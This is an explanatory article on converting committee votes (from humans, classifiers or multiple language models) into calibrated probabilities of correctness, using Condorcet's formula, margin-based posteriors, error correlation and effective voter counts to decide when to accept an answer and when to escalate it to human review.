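# From a committee's agreement to a calibrated confidence: when to accept an answer and when to send it to a human

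## What does it mean to turn a committee's vote into a confidence?

In a committee vote, several voters answer the same question and the most common answer wins. The voters may be people, classifiers, different language models, or a single language model that answers the question several times. Anyone who acts on the winning answer usually also needs a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. A good estimate lets an organisation accept the safe answers automatically and send the doubtful ones to human reviewers.

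Suppose nine voters check an online post against a rule. Seven label it "banned" and two label it "allowed". The platform can accept the majority's label, or it can escalate, which means paying a person to review the post. Assume the platform's threshold for accepting a label without review is a 75% chance that the label is right.

The decision takes three steps. First, the platform counts the votes. The leading label has a vote share of 7/9, about 78%, and a margin of 7 − 2 = 5. Second, the platform converts the count into a posterior, the probability that the leading label is correct given the votes cast. Third, it compares the posterior with the threshold, accepting the label if the posterior is high enough and escalating if not. Most of the difficulty is in the conversion. If the platform skipped it and treated the 78% as the posterior, it would accept the ban.

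Systems like this are already in use or being tested. In content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, score how likely a language model's label is to be correct and send low-scoring labels to a human. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, need someone to establish whether it did. One existing arrangement settles disputed outcomes by a vote that takes 48 to 96 hours. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether three language models could settle the easy questions and leave the rest to human arbitrators. Developers of language models also use committees of other models as judges, and keep a training example only when enough judges agree on it.

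### Why a vote share is not a probability of being right

The share of a committee that votes for an answer can be far from the posterior, the probability that the answer is correct given the votes. If several thousand voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, then on nearly every item about 70% of them pick the right label, and the majority is almost never wrong. The vote share stays near 70%, but the majority deserves a confidence close to 100%. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, that as a crowd grows, its vote share can match how often it is right only if the voters' average accuracy approaches perfection. Their proof assumes that voters err independently once the true answer is fixed.

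If nine voters choose between two labels that were equally likely beforehand, each voter has a 70% chance of being right (its competence), and their errors are independent, then a 7–2 vote implies a posterior probability of about 99% that the majority is right.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the nine voters were exact copies of one another, they would vote 9–0 on every item, a vote share of 100%, but they would be right only 70% of the time, as often as one of them alone. Real committees fall between independent voters and exact copies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives the example of ten model judges who vote 8–2, where three of the eight share a blind spot. Those three votes provide less evidence than three independent opinions would.

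The range of possible answers also matters. Voters who get an arithmetic problem wrong tend to give different wrong numbers, so even a modest plurality for one number is good evidence. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for separate language models answering school mathematics problems, where the vote share was lower than the accuracy. The vote share was higher than the accuracy when the models instead passed answers along a chain, on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

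The posterior also depends on how common each answer was to begin with. If only one post in a hundred breaks the rule, and the nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time on both kinds of post, a 7–2 vote for a ban leaves about a 41% chance that the ban is correct.

### Calibration

Confidences are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are correct. Checking this requires items with known correct answers. The usual tool is a reliability table, which groups the items by confidence and lists how often the answers in each group were correct.

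*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a real one. Nine language models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli sorts the pairs by the entropy of the models' vote, a measure of how divided it was. Each entropy value corresponds to only one way of splitting nine votes, so the results can be regrouped by the size of the leading vote.

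| Votes for the leading label | Vote share | Items | Correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 319 | 90.9% | 9.1 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 178 | 78.7% | 10.2 |
| 7 | 77.8% | 159 | 64.8% | 13.0 |
| 6 | 66.7% | 176 | 61.4% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 55.6% | 145 | 46.9% | 8.7 |

(The remaining 23 items had no label with five votes.)

In every row the vote share is too high. Labels with seven votes were correct about 65% of the time. With 159 items, the sampling error is roughly seven points either way, so the true figure is probably below 75%. If the platform's voters behaved like this panel, the platform ought to send the post to a reviewer, even though the raw vote share would have cleared the threshold. The comparison is only an illustration, because Kohli's models chose among three labels and the platform's voters choose between two.

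Such a table is often summarised by its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of items in each group. Here it is about 9 points. Singer and colleagues report an average of 12.0 points for vote shares across 39 datasets labelled by people, but in those datasets the vote share was on average too low. A fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from every vote share, would therefore help one committee and harm another. They also tested the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each voter's pattern of mistakes from the votes alone and weights the votes accordingly. Its average error was 13.6 points, and it tended to be overconfident.

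A confidence can also rank answers well and still be miscalibrated. In the table above, accuracy rises with the number of votes throughout, so the vote share orders the groups correctly even though each number is wrong. Huang and colleagues measured the two properties separately on the school mathematics problems. For ranking they used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). The vote share had an AUROC of 83% and a calibration error of 18.0 points. They then applied Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve that changes their values but keeps their order. The calibration error fell to 2.9 points and the AUROC stayed at 83%.

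A team that can review exactly 200 items a day needs only a good ranking, since it reviews the 200 items with the lowest scores. A platform with a 75% threshold must also know which score corresponds to a 75% chance of being right.

A confidence can also be calibrated without helping anyone choose which answers to review. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of all items, so a system that gave every answer a confidence of 72% would be calibrated on that set but would rank no answer above another. Recalibrating with an order-preserving curve cannot fix a bad ranking. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models by having them answer hard science questions repeatedly. The answers a Llama model gave most consistently were right 28.6% of the time, less often than those it gave least consistently.

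### Error correlation, acceptance rate and selective risk

The error correlation between two voters measures how much more often they are wrong on the same items than they would be by chance. It is 0 when their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same items. For example, if two voters are each wrong on 30 of 100 items and the correlation is 0, both are wrong on about 9 items, because the second voter is wrong on about 30% of the 30 items the first got wrong. If the correlation is 1, both are wrong on the same 30.

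For values in between, let *q* be each voter's error rate and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong is *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.39, the average correlation Kohli found among the nine models, this is 0.09 + 0.39 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17, or about 17 items in 100. If the first voter is wrong on an item, the chance that the second is also wrong rises from 30% to 57%. The second vote therefore adds much less evidence than an independent vote would, and the posterior for a given vote is lower.

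Once a threshold is set, the acceptance rate is the fraction of items that the system accepts without review; research on selective prediction calls this coverage. If a system accepts 80 labels out of 100 and escalates 20, its acceptance rate is 80%. The selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers only. If 4 of those 80 labels are wrong, the selective risk is 5%.

Kota's trial on 1,189 prediction-market questions shows how acceptance rate and selective risk fall together. Accepting every majority answer would have given a selective risk of 17.1%. The three models were unanimous on 978 questions and were right on 88.34% of these. They split 2–1 on the other 211, and the majority was right on 57.82%. A rule that accepts only unanimous answers therefore has an acceptance rate of 82.3% and a selective risk of 11.7%. Kota also tested a stricter rule, which accepts a unanimous answer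 only if the models' own stated confidence is above the median. This lowers the acceptance rate to 47.4% and the selective risk to 2.1%.

In absolute numbers, the unanimity rule sends reviewers 89 wrong answers and 122 correct ones, and accepts 114 wrong answers without review. Answers are more likely to be wrong when the models disagree, but more than half of all the mistakes are on questions where they agreed.

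Selective risk is an average, so it can look acceptable even when the accepted answers with the least agreement are often wrong. If Kohli's panel accepted every label with at least seven votes, it would accept 656 of the 1,000 items, and 18.8% of these would be wrong, but the error rate among labels with exactly seven votes would be 35%. Raising the requirement to eight votes cuts the acceptance rate from 65.6% to 49.7% and the selective risk from 18.8% to 13.5%. A threshold applies to each answer separately, so the platform in the opening example should look at the 35% error rate for labels with exactly seven votes.

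### Kinds of committee

The same 7–2 count can come from very different committees, and the reasons why their errors coincide differ too.

A secret ballot stops human voters from influencing one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists causes that can affect many voters at once even under a secret ballot, including shared evidence, a shared language and method, and distractions such as noise or heat. If a witness lies convincingly, every juror who heard the testimony is more likely to be wrong, even if the jurors never talk to each other.

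Different language models, like people on a panel, can each answer without seeing the others' answers. But as Hossain and colleagues point out, models may share training data and training procedures, so a committee drawn from several companies can still have common blind spots.

A single model can also form a committee by answering the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice. The vote share then estimates how likely the model is to *produce* an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain the difference with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time and the task is to predict the next toss. The best policy is to predict heads every time, so an ideal predictor sampled nine times would vote 9–0 for heads and be right on 60% of tosses. In practice, a model's agreement with itself does carry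 some information. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive rank correlation between self-agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and test it covers, though the correlation never exceeded 0.6.

Voters may also confer before they vote. Discussion can spread good or bad arguments, and the final count then includes people or models who were merely persuaded by others. Kota tested the three market-settling models with and without discussion. Majority voting was right on 82.93% of questions without discussion and 76.11% with one round of it. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading the others to abandon correct answers.

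That explanation looks too strong for the data. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed during the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, whereas accuracy fell by about 80 questions. The two runs seem to have differed before any discussion. When the models agreed from the start, they were correct on 80.24% of questions in the discussion run and 88.34% in the other. Huang and colleagues give a better reason for caution, since they found overconfidence when models passed answers along a chain. A platform whose voters confer should check its confidences on votes taken after discussion, because a reliability table built from separate answers may not apply to them.

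## What would the vote show if the voters erred independently?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published an essay on how likely a majority decision is to be correct. His model assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, an exact formula converts the vote count into a posterior probability that the majority is correct. Real committees seldom meet these conditions, but the formula shows how informative a vote would be if every voter added independent evidence.

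### Condorcet's formula

Suppose nine voters, each right 70% of the time, vote 7–2 to ban a post, and the two labels were equally likely beforehand. If the post breaks the rule, seven voters are right and two are wrong, which has a probability of 36 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3², or about 26.7%. The 36 is the number of ways to pick the two dissenters. If the post is allowed, seven voters are wrong and two are right, which has a probability of 36 × 0.3⁷ × 0.7², or about 0.39%. The 7–2 vote is therefore about 69 times as likely when the ban is correct as when it is mistaken.

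By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Equal priors mean odds of 1, so the posterior odds are about 69 to 1, a probability of 0.986.

Most of the terms in the ratio cancel. The 36 appears on both sides, and each dissenting vote offsets one vote from the majority. What remains is the fifth power of 0.7/0.3, and five is the margin. For competence *p*, prior probability *r* and margin *m*, the general formula is:

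posterior odds = *r*/(1 − *r*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵐ

Condorcet's version assumes equal priors. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) derives a version that lets the prior vary. For the nine voters and equal priors, List's version gives the posteriors below. The last column shows how often each split would occur.

| Vote | Margin | Posterior | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 1 | 0.70 | 24.5% |
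| 6–3 | 3 | 0.927 | 28.8% |
| 7–2 | 5 | 0.986 | 27.1% |
| 8–1 | 7 | 0.997 | 15.6% |
| 9–0 | 9 | 0.9995 | 4.0% |

A 5–4 vote gives the same confidence as a single vote, because four votes on each side cancel. Each further step down the table multiplies the odds that the majority is right by (7/3)², or about 5.4. If the platform's voters erred independently, only the 5–4 votes would fall below its 75% threshold and go to a reviewer.

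An unequal prior can outweigh a large majority. In log-odds, the prior and the votes add. Each vote of margin contributes ln(7/3), about 0.85. If only one post in a hundred breaks the rule, the prior contributes −ln 99, about −4.6, which cancels about 5.4 votes of margin. A 7–2 vote for a ban has a margin of five, so the ban is still less likely than not to be right. An 8–1 vote raises the probability to 79% and a unanimous vote to 95%. After a 5–4 vote for a ban, the probability is only 2%, so the platform should side with the minority. If one post in ten breaks the rule, a 7–2 vote for a ban is right with probability 88%.

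The platform would then need a different cut-off for each label. With a 1% prior, a ban needs at least eight of the nine votes to pass the 75% threshold, whereas "allowed" passes even with four.

### The margin and the proportion

The formula depends on the number of voters and the vote share only through the margin. List illustrates this with two juries. In one, all 12 jurors vote "guilty". In the other, 507 of 1,000 vote "guilty" and 493 vote "innocent". If every juror has the same competence, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 votes and the first jury's is 12.

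List uses this result to criticise the usual definition of a special majority, which requires a fixed proportion of the votes, such as two-thirds, for a weighty decision. Suppose a court wants to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least *c*. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest margin that suffices:

*m* ≥ ln[ *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* ] / ln[ *p*/(1 − *p*) ]

The required margin does not depend on the size of the jury either. With a competence of 0.6, a prior probability of guilt of 0.001 and a required probability of 0.99, the margin must be at least 29 votes. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, and a smaller jury could never convict. In a jury of 600, 315 votes (52.5%) would be enough, so no fixed proportion is the right standard for both juries.

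Requiring a fixed proportion of votes can also make large juries useless. Suppose each juror has a competence of 0.6 and conviction requires two-thirds of the votes. As the jury grows, the share voting to convict a guilty defendant settles near 60%, so the chance of convicting that defendant falls towards zero. If conviction instead requires a fixed margin of votes, the chance rises towards one, because a 60–40 split in a large enough jury exceeds any fixed margin.

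List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, applies the argument to the German Bundestag, which needs a two-thirds majority to change the constitution. The chamber had 402 members in 1949 and 672 in 1994. A two-thirds majority of 402 members is a margin of 134 votes, which takes only about 60% of the votes among 672 members. List does not conclude that the Bundestag should change its rule. A legislature may have other reasons to require a fixed proportion, such as protecting minorities, and there may be no independent fact about which constitution is correct. These reasons matter little for a committee of classifiers. If the platform expanded its committee from nine voters to fifteen, equally competent and independent, a 10–5 vote would deserve the same confidence as a 7–2 vote in the smaller committee, although the majority's share would fall from 78% to 67%.

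List proves that the proportion determines the posterior if and only if each voter's competence falls as the committee grows, according to the function *p*(*n*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*/*n*)), where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is a positive constant. The odds of a single voter being right are then e^(*k*/*n*). Raising them to the power of the margin, *m*, gives e^(*km*/*n*), which depends only on the margin as a fraction of the committee. For *p*(9) to equal 0.7, *k* must be about 7.6. Competence then drops to 0.60 with 18 voters and 0.52 with 90. A 14–4 vote among the 18 gives the same posterior as a 7–2 vote among the nine, but larger committees are less accurate overall. The majority of 90 voters would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 90% for nine.

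List suggests that one reason competence might fall is that people may put in less effort when they are one voter among many, but he offers no evidence that it falls at the required rate. This explanation does not fit language models that answer separately, since the number of other models answering does not affect a model's answers. When a platform adds weaker models to its committee, average competence does fall, but List's proof requires every voter to become weaker by the same amount, so it does not justify using the proportion in that case.

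### The accuracy of majority rule and the posterior after a vote

Condorcet is better known for his jury theorem, which concerns how often majority rule is right across many decisions. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of an odd-sized committee's majority vote increases with the committee's size and approaches 100%.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that accuracy rises as the committee grows. Two voters added to the committee of nine can change the outcome only if the original margin was one. If the majority was right by 5–4, the outcome becomes wrong only if both newcomers are wrong, which happens on 1.5% of all items. If the majority was wrong by 5–4, two correct newcomers reverse the error, which happens on 3.6% of all items. Adding them raises accuracy from 90.1%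 to 92.2%, a gain of about 2.1 percentage points. Whenever competence exceeds one half, such corrections outnumber new errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both parts of the theorem as controversial, and later researchers have derived rival results in which a small group is best or a very large one remains fallible.

The 90.1% is an average over all the votes nine such voters might cast. It is the right confidence for someone who learns which label won but not the count. Someone who knows the count should use the posterior for that count, which ranges from 0.70 to 0.9995. If the platform gave every majority label a confidence of 90.1%, it would accept every label that won 5–4, and 30% of those labels would be wrong.

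A larger committee does not remove the difference. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, with a fair coin to break ties. Their majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes, but with probability 0.845 after an 8–6 split. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a user who trusts the panel less after a narrow vote may be responding correctly to the evidence.

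### More than two answers

The same use of Bayes' theorem works when voters choose among several answers, given an assumption about where the wrong votes go. Suppose there are *L* possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and a voter who errs is equally likely to pick any of the *L* − 1 wrong ones. Each vote for an answer then multiplies its odds against any rival by

*b* = *p*(*L* − 1)/(1 − *p*)

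The posterior for an answer with *v* votes is *b*ᵛ divided by the sum, over all answers, of *b* raised to the number of votes each received, including answers with no votes.

With three answers and a competence of 0.7, *b* is 0.7/0.15, or about 4.67. The leading answer has a posterior of 0.82 if nine voters split 5–4–0, and 0.98 if they split 5–2–2. With only two answers, a 5–4 split gave only 0.70. The third answer helps because independent mistakes tend to be split between the two wrong answers.

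A vote counts as evidence if the voter is right more often than 1/*L*, the rate for random guessing, even if that is less than half of the time. With three answers, a voter who is right 40% of the time still adds a little evidence.

The gain depends on the mistakes being spread evenly. If one wrong answer is tempting, most errors fall on it, and five votes for it are much more likely than the formula assumes. Questions built around a common misconception are closer to the two-answer case, however many options they list.

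### Voters of unequal competence

Voters usually differ in ability. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush studied how a group with a common goal but different abilities should combine its opinions. The best rule is a weighted vote. Shapley and Grofman state in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that, when votes are independent and the two options are equally likely beforehand, each voter's weight should be proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right.

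These weights follow from Condorcet's formula. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each voter adds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the side they vote for. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero. A voter who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

Suppose seven of the nine voters have a competence of 0.64 and two have a competence of 0.91. The average is still 0.70. Each weaker voter has a weight of 0.58 and each stronger one 2.31. If the seven weaker voters choose "banned" and the two stronger ones choose "allowed", the weights total 4.03 for "banned" and 4.63 for "allowed". The ban wins 7–2 but has only a 35% chance of being correct. If two of the weaker voters are the dissenters instead, its chance is 99.8%. The equal-competence formula gives 98.6% in both cases.

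Sometimes the best rule is to follow one voter. If an expert has a competence of 0.9 and two other voters have 0.6 each, the expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' combined 0.81. When the two outvote the expert, the expert is still right with probability 0.8. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* describes the general conditions under which a group should use a simple majority, a weighted majority or a single expert.

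Weighting requires the platform to estimate each voter's competence, and an error in the estimate becomes an error in the posterior. A voter who scores 99% on a small test gets a weight of 4.6, but if the voter's true accuracy is 90%, the weight should be 2.2.

### What the formula assumes

To use Condorcet's formula, the platform needs to know the voters' competence. The voters' errors must also be symmetric, meaning that voters are equally likely to be right whichever answer is true, and their votes must be independent given the true answer.

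If each voter's competence is fixed at 0.7, the formula gives a higher posterior to a 56–44 vote (margin 12) than to a 10–0 vote (margin 10). Yet with a hundred such voters, the correct answer should win by about 40 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. A margin of 12 suggests that the voters are less competent than 0.7 or that this question is hard.

In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) treat every competence between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely before the vote, then use the vote to update both the competence and the probability of each answer. In their model, the majority's answer has a probability of 0.9995 after a 10–0 vote but only 0.884 after a 56–44 vote.

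The posterior in this model depends on the size of the committee as well as the margin. With a margin of five, it is 0.984 for a 5–0 vote, 0.945 for 7–2 and 0.868 for 12–7. As the committee grows without limit, the posterior falls to one half if the margin stays fixed, but approaches one if the winning proportion stays fixed. Committee size matters because the voters' competence is unknown. Romeijn and Atkinson let competence differ between guilty and innocent defendants, but the posterior is the same if the two competences are equal and unknown.

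For the nine voters, Romeijn and Atkinson's model gives a probability of 0.62 that the majority is right after a 5–4 vote, and 0.83 after 6–3. When the voters' competence is known to be 0.7, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.927. The model's figures depend on its uniform prior over competence. Romeijn and Atkinson suggest a prior concentrated near one half for small juries, where unanimity may come from groupthink rather than skill.

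Testing the voters on labelled items does not fully solve the problem, because a test measures their average competence, not their competence on the item at hand. Sasahara and colleagues compare 14 advisers who are right 70% of the time on every item with 14 who are right 51% of the time on half the items and 89% on the rest. Average competence is 70% in both cases, but the majority's accuracy falls from 94% to 76%. The posterior changes even more. In the mixed case, an 8–6 split implies only about a 52% chance that the majority is right, because nearly all such narrow splits occur on the hard items.

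Suppose the voters recognise 80% of the posts that break the rule but only 60% of those that are allowed. Each vote for a ban multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each vote for "allowed" divides them by 0.6/0.2 = 3. With equal priors, a 7–2 vote for a ban is correct with probability 0.93, and a 7–2 vote for "allowed" is correct with probability 0.998. Votes to ban are weaker evidence because these voters mistakenly vote to ban 40% of allowed posts.

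The margin alone no longer determines the posterior. The probability that a ban is right is 0.97 after a 5–0 vote for it, 0.65 after a 12–7 vote and below 0.01 after a 25–20 vote, although the margin is five each time. The last figure is so low because 20 votes for "allowed" would be very unusual if the post really broke the rule. List shows that with asymmetric errors, neither a fixed margin nor a fixed proportion gives the same standard of proof for committees of every size. The platform should therefore measure its voters' accuracy separately for each kind of post.

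The formula requires the voters' errors to be independent given the truth, meaning that among posts that really break the rule, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Competent voters still agree more often than chance under this assumption, because each tends to choose the true answer.

Varying difficulty is enough to break this condition. In the mixture of easy and hard items, the advisers answer separately, and their errors on each item are independent. Across all items, however, one adviser's mistake means the item is probably hard, so the chance that a second adviser is also wrong rises from 30% to 42%.

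Sorting the items by difficulty restores independence within each group, but competence on the hard items is only 0.51. On misleading items competence could fall below one half, and adding voters would then make the majority less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in the working paper *Jury Theorems*, argue that the independence and competence most jury theorems require are in fundamental tension. A platform that relies on average competence has to allow for shared errors.

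## How far do the errors of different voters coincide?

Voters who answer separately make errors on the same items for two main reasons. First, some items are harder than others. A blurred screenshot, for example, brings every voter closer to guessing. Second, voters can share a misconception. If none of them knows that a harmless-looking phrase is an insult in some community, most will wrongly label the post "allowed".

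Both causes lower the posterior, because the platform sees only the votes and not the kind of post. Suppose nine voters are right 90% of the time on half of the posts and 50% of the time on the other half. Their average competence is still 70%. A 7–2 majority is almost certainly right on an easy post, but right only half the time on a hard one. About 45% of 7–2 votes come from hard posts, so a platform that cannot tell the two kinds apart should be about 78% confident in the majority.

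For a shared misconception, suppose the voters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the posts but only 30% of the time on the rest. Average competence is again 70%, and the error correlation is about 0.19 in both cases. With the two labels equally likely beforehand, the posteriors are:

| Vote | Independent errors | Hard posts | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3 | 0.927 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
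| 7–2 | 0.986 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 8–1 | 0.997 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 9–0 | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.93 |

Hard posts mostly make divided votes less reliable, since nine voters who are guessing rarely agree. A shared misconception does more to make lopsided votes unreliable, because it can lead nearly all the voters to the same wrong label.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output counts as correct. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told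 not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile.

All 27 programs passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so being taught in the same place does not explain the shared failures.

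Knight and Leveson suggest that programs fail together both because parts of the problem are hard and because people share misconceptions. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. But this mistake caused only eight cases in which more than one program failed on the same input. A shared misconception raises the error correlation only if it causes errors on the same items.

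The programmers were students, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and there was only one task. Knight and Leveson themselves caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence for programs that must almost never fail. Extra versions can still be useful, but their reliability may fall short of what the theory predicts.

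### The phi coefficient and the effective number of voters

To measure how far errors coincide, an analyst takes items with known answers and writes down a 1 for each item a voter gets wrong and a 0 for each item the voter gets right. This list is the voter's error vector. The error correlation between two voters is the correlation between their vectors, known as the phi coefficient. For voters with error rates *q*₁ and *q*₂ who are both wrong on a fraction *q*₁₂ of the items, it is:

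*φ* = (*q*₁₂ − *q*₁*q*₂) / √[*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)]

The coefficient *φ* can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two programs contained the same mistake about when three points lie on a straight line. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and the other on 37 of those same inputs. For these failures, *φ* is only 0.40.

Agreement between voters cannot replace error vectors as a measure of shared errors, because voters also agree when they are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in Indian languages. On the subjective rubric, which rated how acceptable the language was, the correlation was 0.36 between models and 0.36 between humans, but only 0.21 between models and humans. The models' agreement with each other would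 not have shown how far they were from the human raters. On a rubric with checkable requirements, the correlation between models and humans rose to 0.42, close to the 0.47 between humans.

For a whole committee, the usual summary is the average *φ* over all pairs, which can be turned into an effective number of voters. The fraction of voters who are wrong varies from item to item. If *n* voters err independently and equally often, the variance of that fraction is one voter's variance divided by *n*. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*. The effective number is the size of an independent committee with the same variance:

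*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

With nine voters and *φ* = 0.39, the effective number of voters is 9/4.12, or about 2.2. With five voters it would be 1.95, and with a hundred it would be 2.52. If added voters are as correlated as the original ones, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*φ*, about 2.6, however many are added.

### Nine models from seven families

Kohli published such a measurement in May 2026. The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The 1,000 sentence pairs already described come from the MNLI dataset. Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 items each from SNLI, which poses the same task, and AlphaNLI, where the models chose between two hypotheses. These items also had 100 annotators each.

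| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average *φ* | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Effective number of humans (simulated) | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

To predict the panel's accuracy, Kohli estimated how often each model gives each label when a given label is correct, separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators. Kohli then simulated votes with those frequencies, drawing each model's vote independently. On MNLI, the real panel's accuracy was 22 points lower than the simulated panel's (95% confidence interval 19.5 to 24.1).

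The nine MNLI models were wrong on 32.5% of the items on average. If their errors had been independent across the items, all nine would have been right on about 29 of the 1,000 items and all nine wrong on fewer than one. Instead, all nine were right on 290 and all nine wrong on 51. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of those 51 items, so only 290 of the 319 unanimous answers (90.9%) were correct. Kohli gives a figure of 99.99% for independent voters of this quality.

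Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the shortfall. Kohli attributes 6.8% of the shortfall to difficulty when using the three levels of disagreement, and 13.5% when using ten. In another test, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar human disagreement, which reduced the average *φ* from 0.39 to 0.06. Some of the remainder may still be difficulty rather than misconception, since an item can be hard for models without dividing people. But the models show signs of a common bias. "Contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items but made up 51% of the wrong answers on the items that every model missed.

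Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Two models from the same company had an average *φ* only 0.047 higher than two from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Having seven voters instead of nine explains only part of that fall, because seven voters at the original correlation would have had an effective number of about 2.1. The average *φ* among the seven must therefore have risen to about 0.44. Kohli attributes this to the best models concentrating their errors on the same hard items.

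The panel beat its best member by only 0.2 points on MNLI and lost to it on the other two datasets. A platform would have needed labelled items to learn which model was best, so these results do not show that it could have done better by using one model. Choosing the best model on the same items that measure its accuracy also slightly overstates that accuracy. When Kohli weighted each MNLI vote by the model's accuracy on other labelled items, the panel's accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

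The human comparison is weaker than it looks. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of 100 instead of following individual annotators. The simulated humans have error correlations of only about 0.08 to 0.16, well below the models'. However, the same pool supplied the correct answers. With two possible labels, the majority of annotators is always right by this standard, so the human errors cannot include a misconception that most people share, while the models' errors can include one that most models share.

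Kohli took equal numbers of items from the low, medium and high thirds of human disagreement, so ambiguous sentence pairs are common, and some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a preference task with fixed correct answers, so ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average *φ* to 0.46. All the tasks were classification or choices between two options, and the confidence intervals do not account for uncertainty from the choice of models.

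### Stronger models and larger committees

Newer models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may overlap more. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, where a judge must pick the better response. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.41 independent voters. On the same pairs, ten judges built from five small open-weight models were right 63% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.18.

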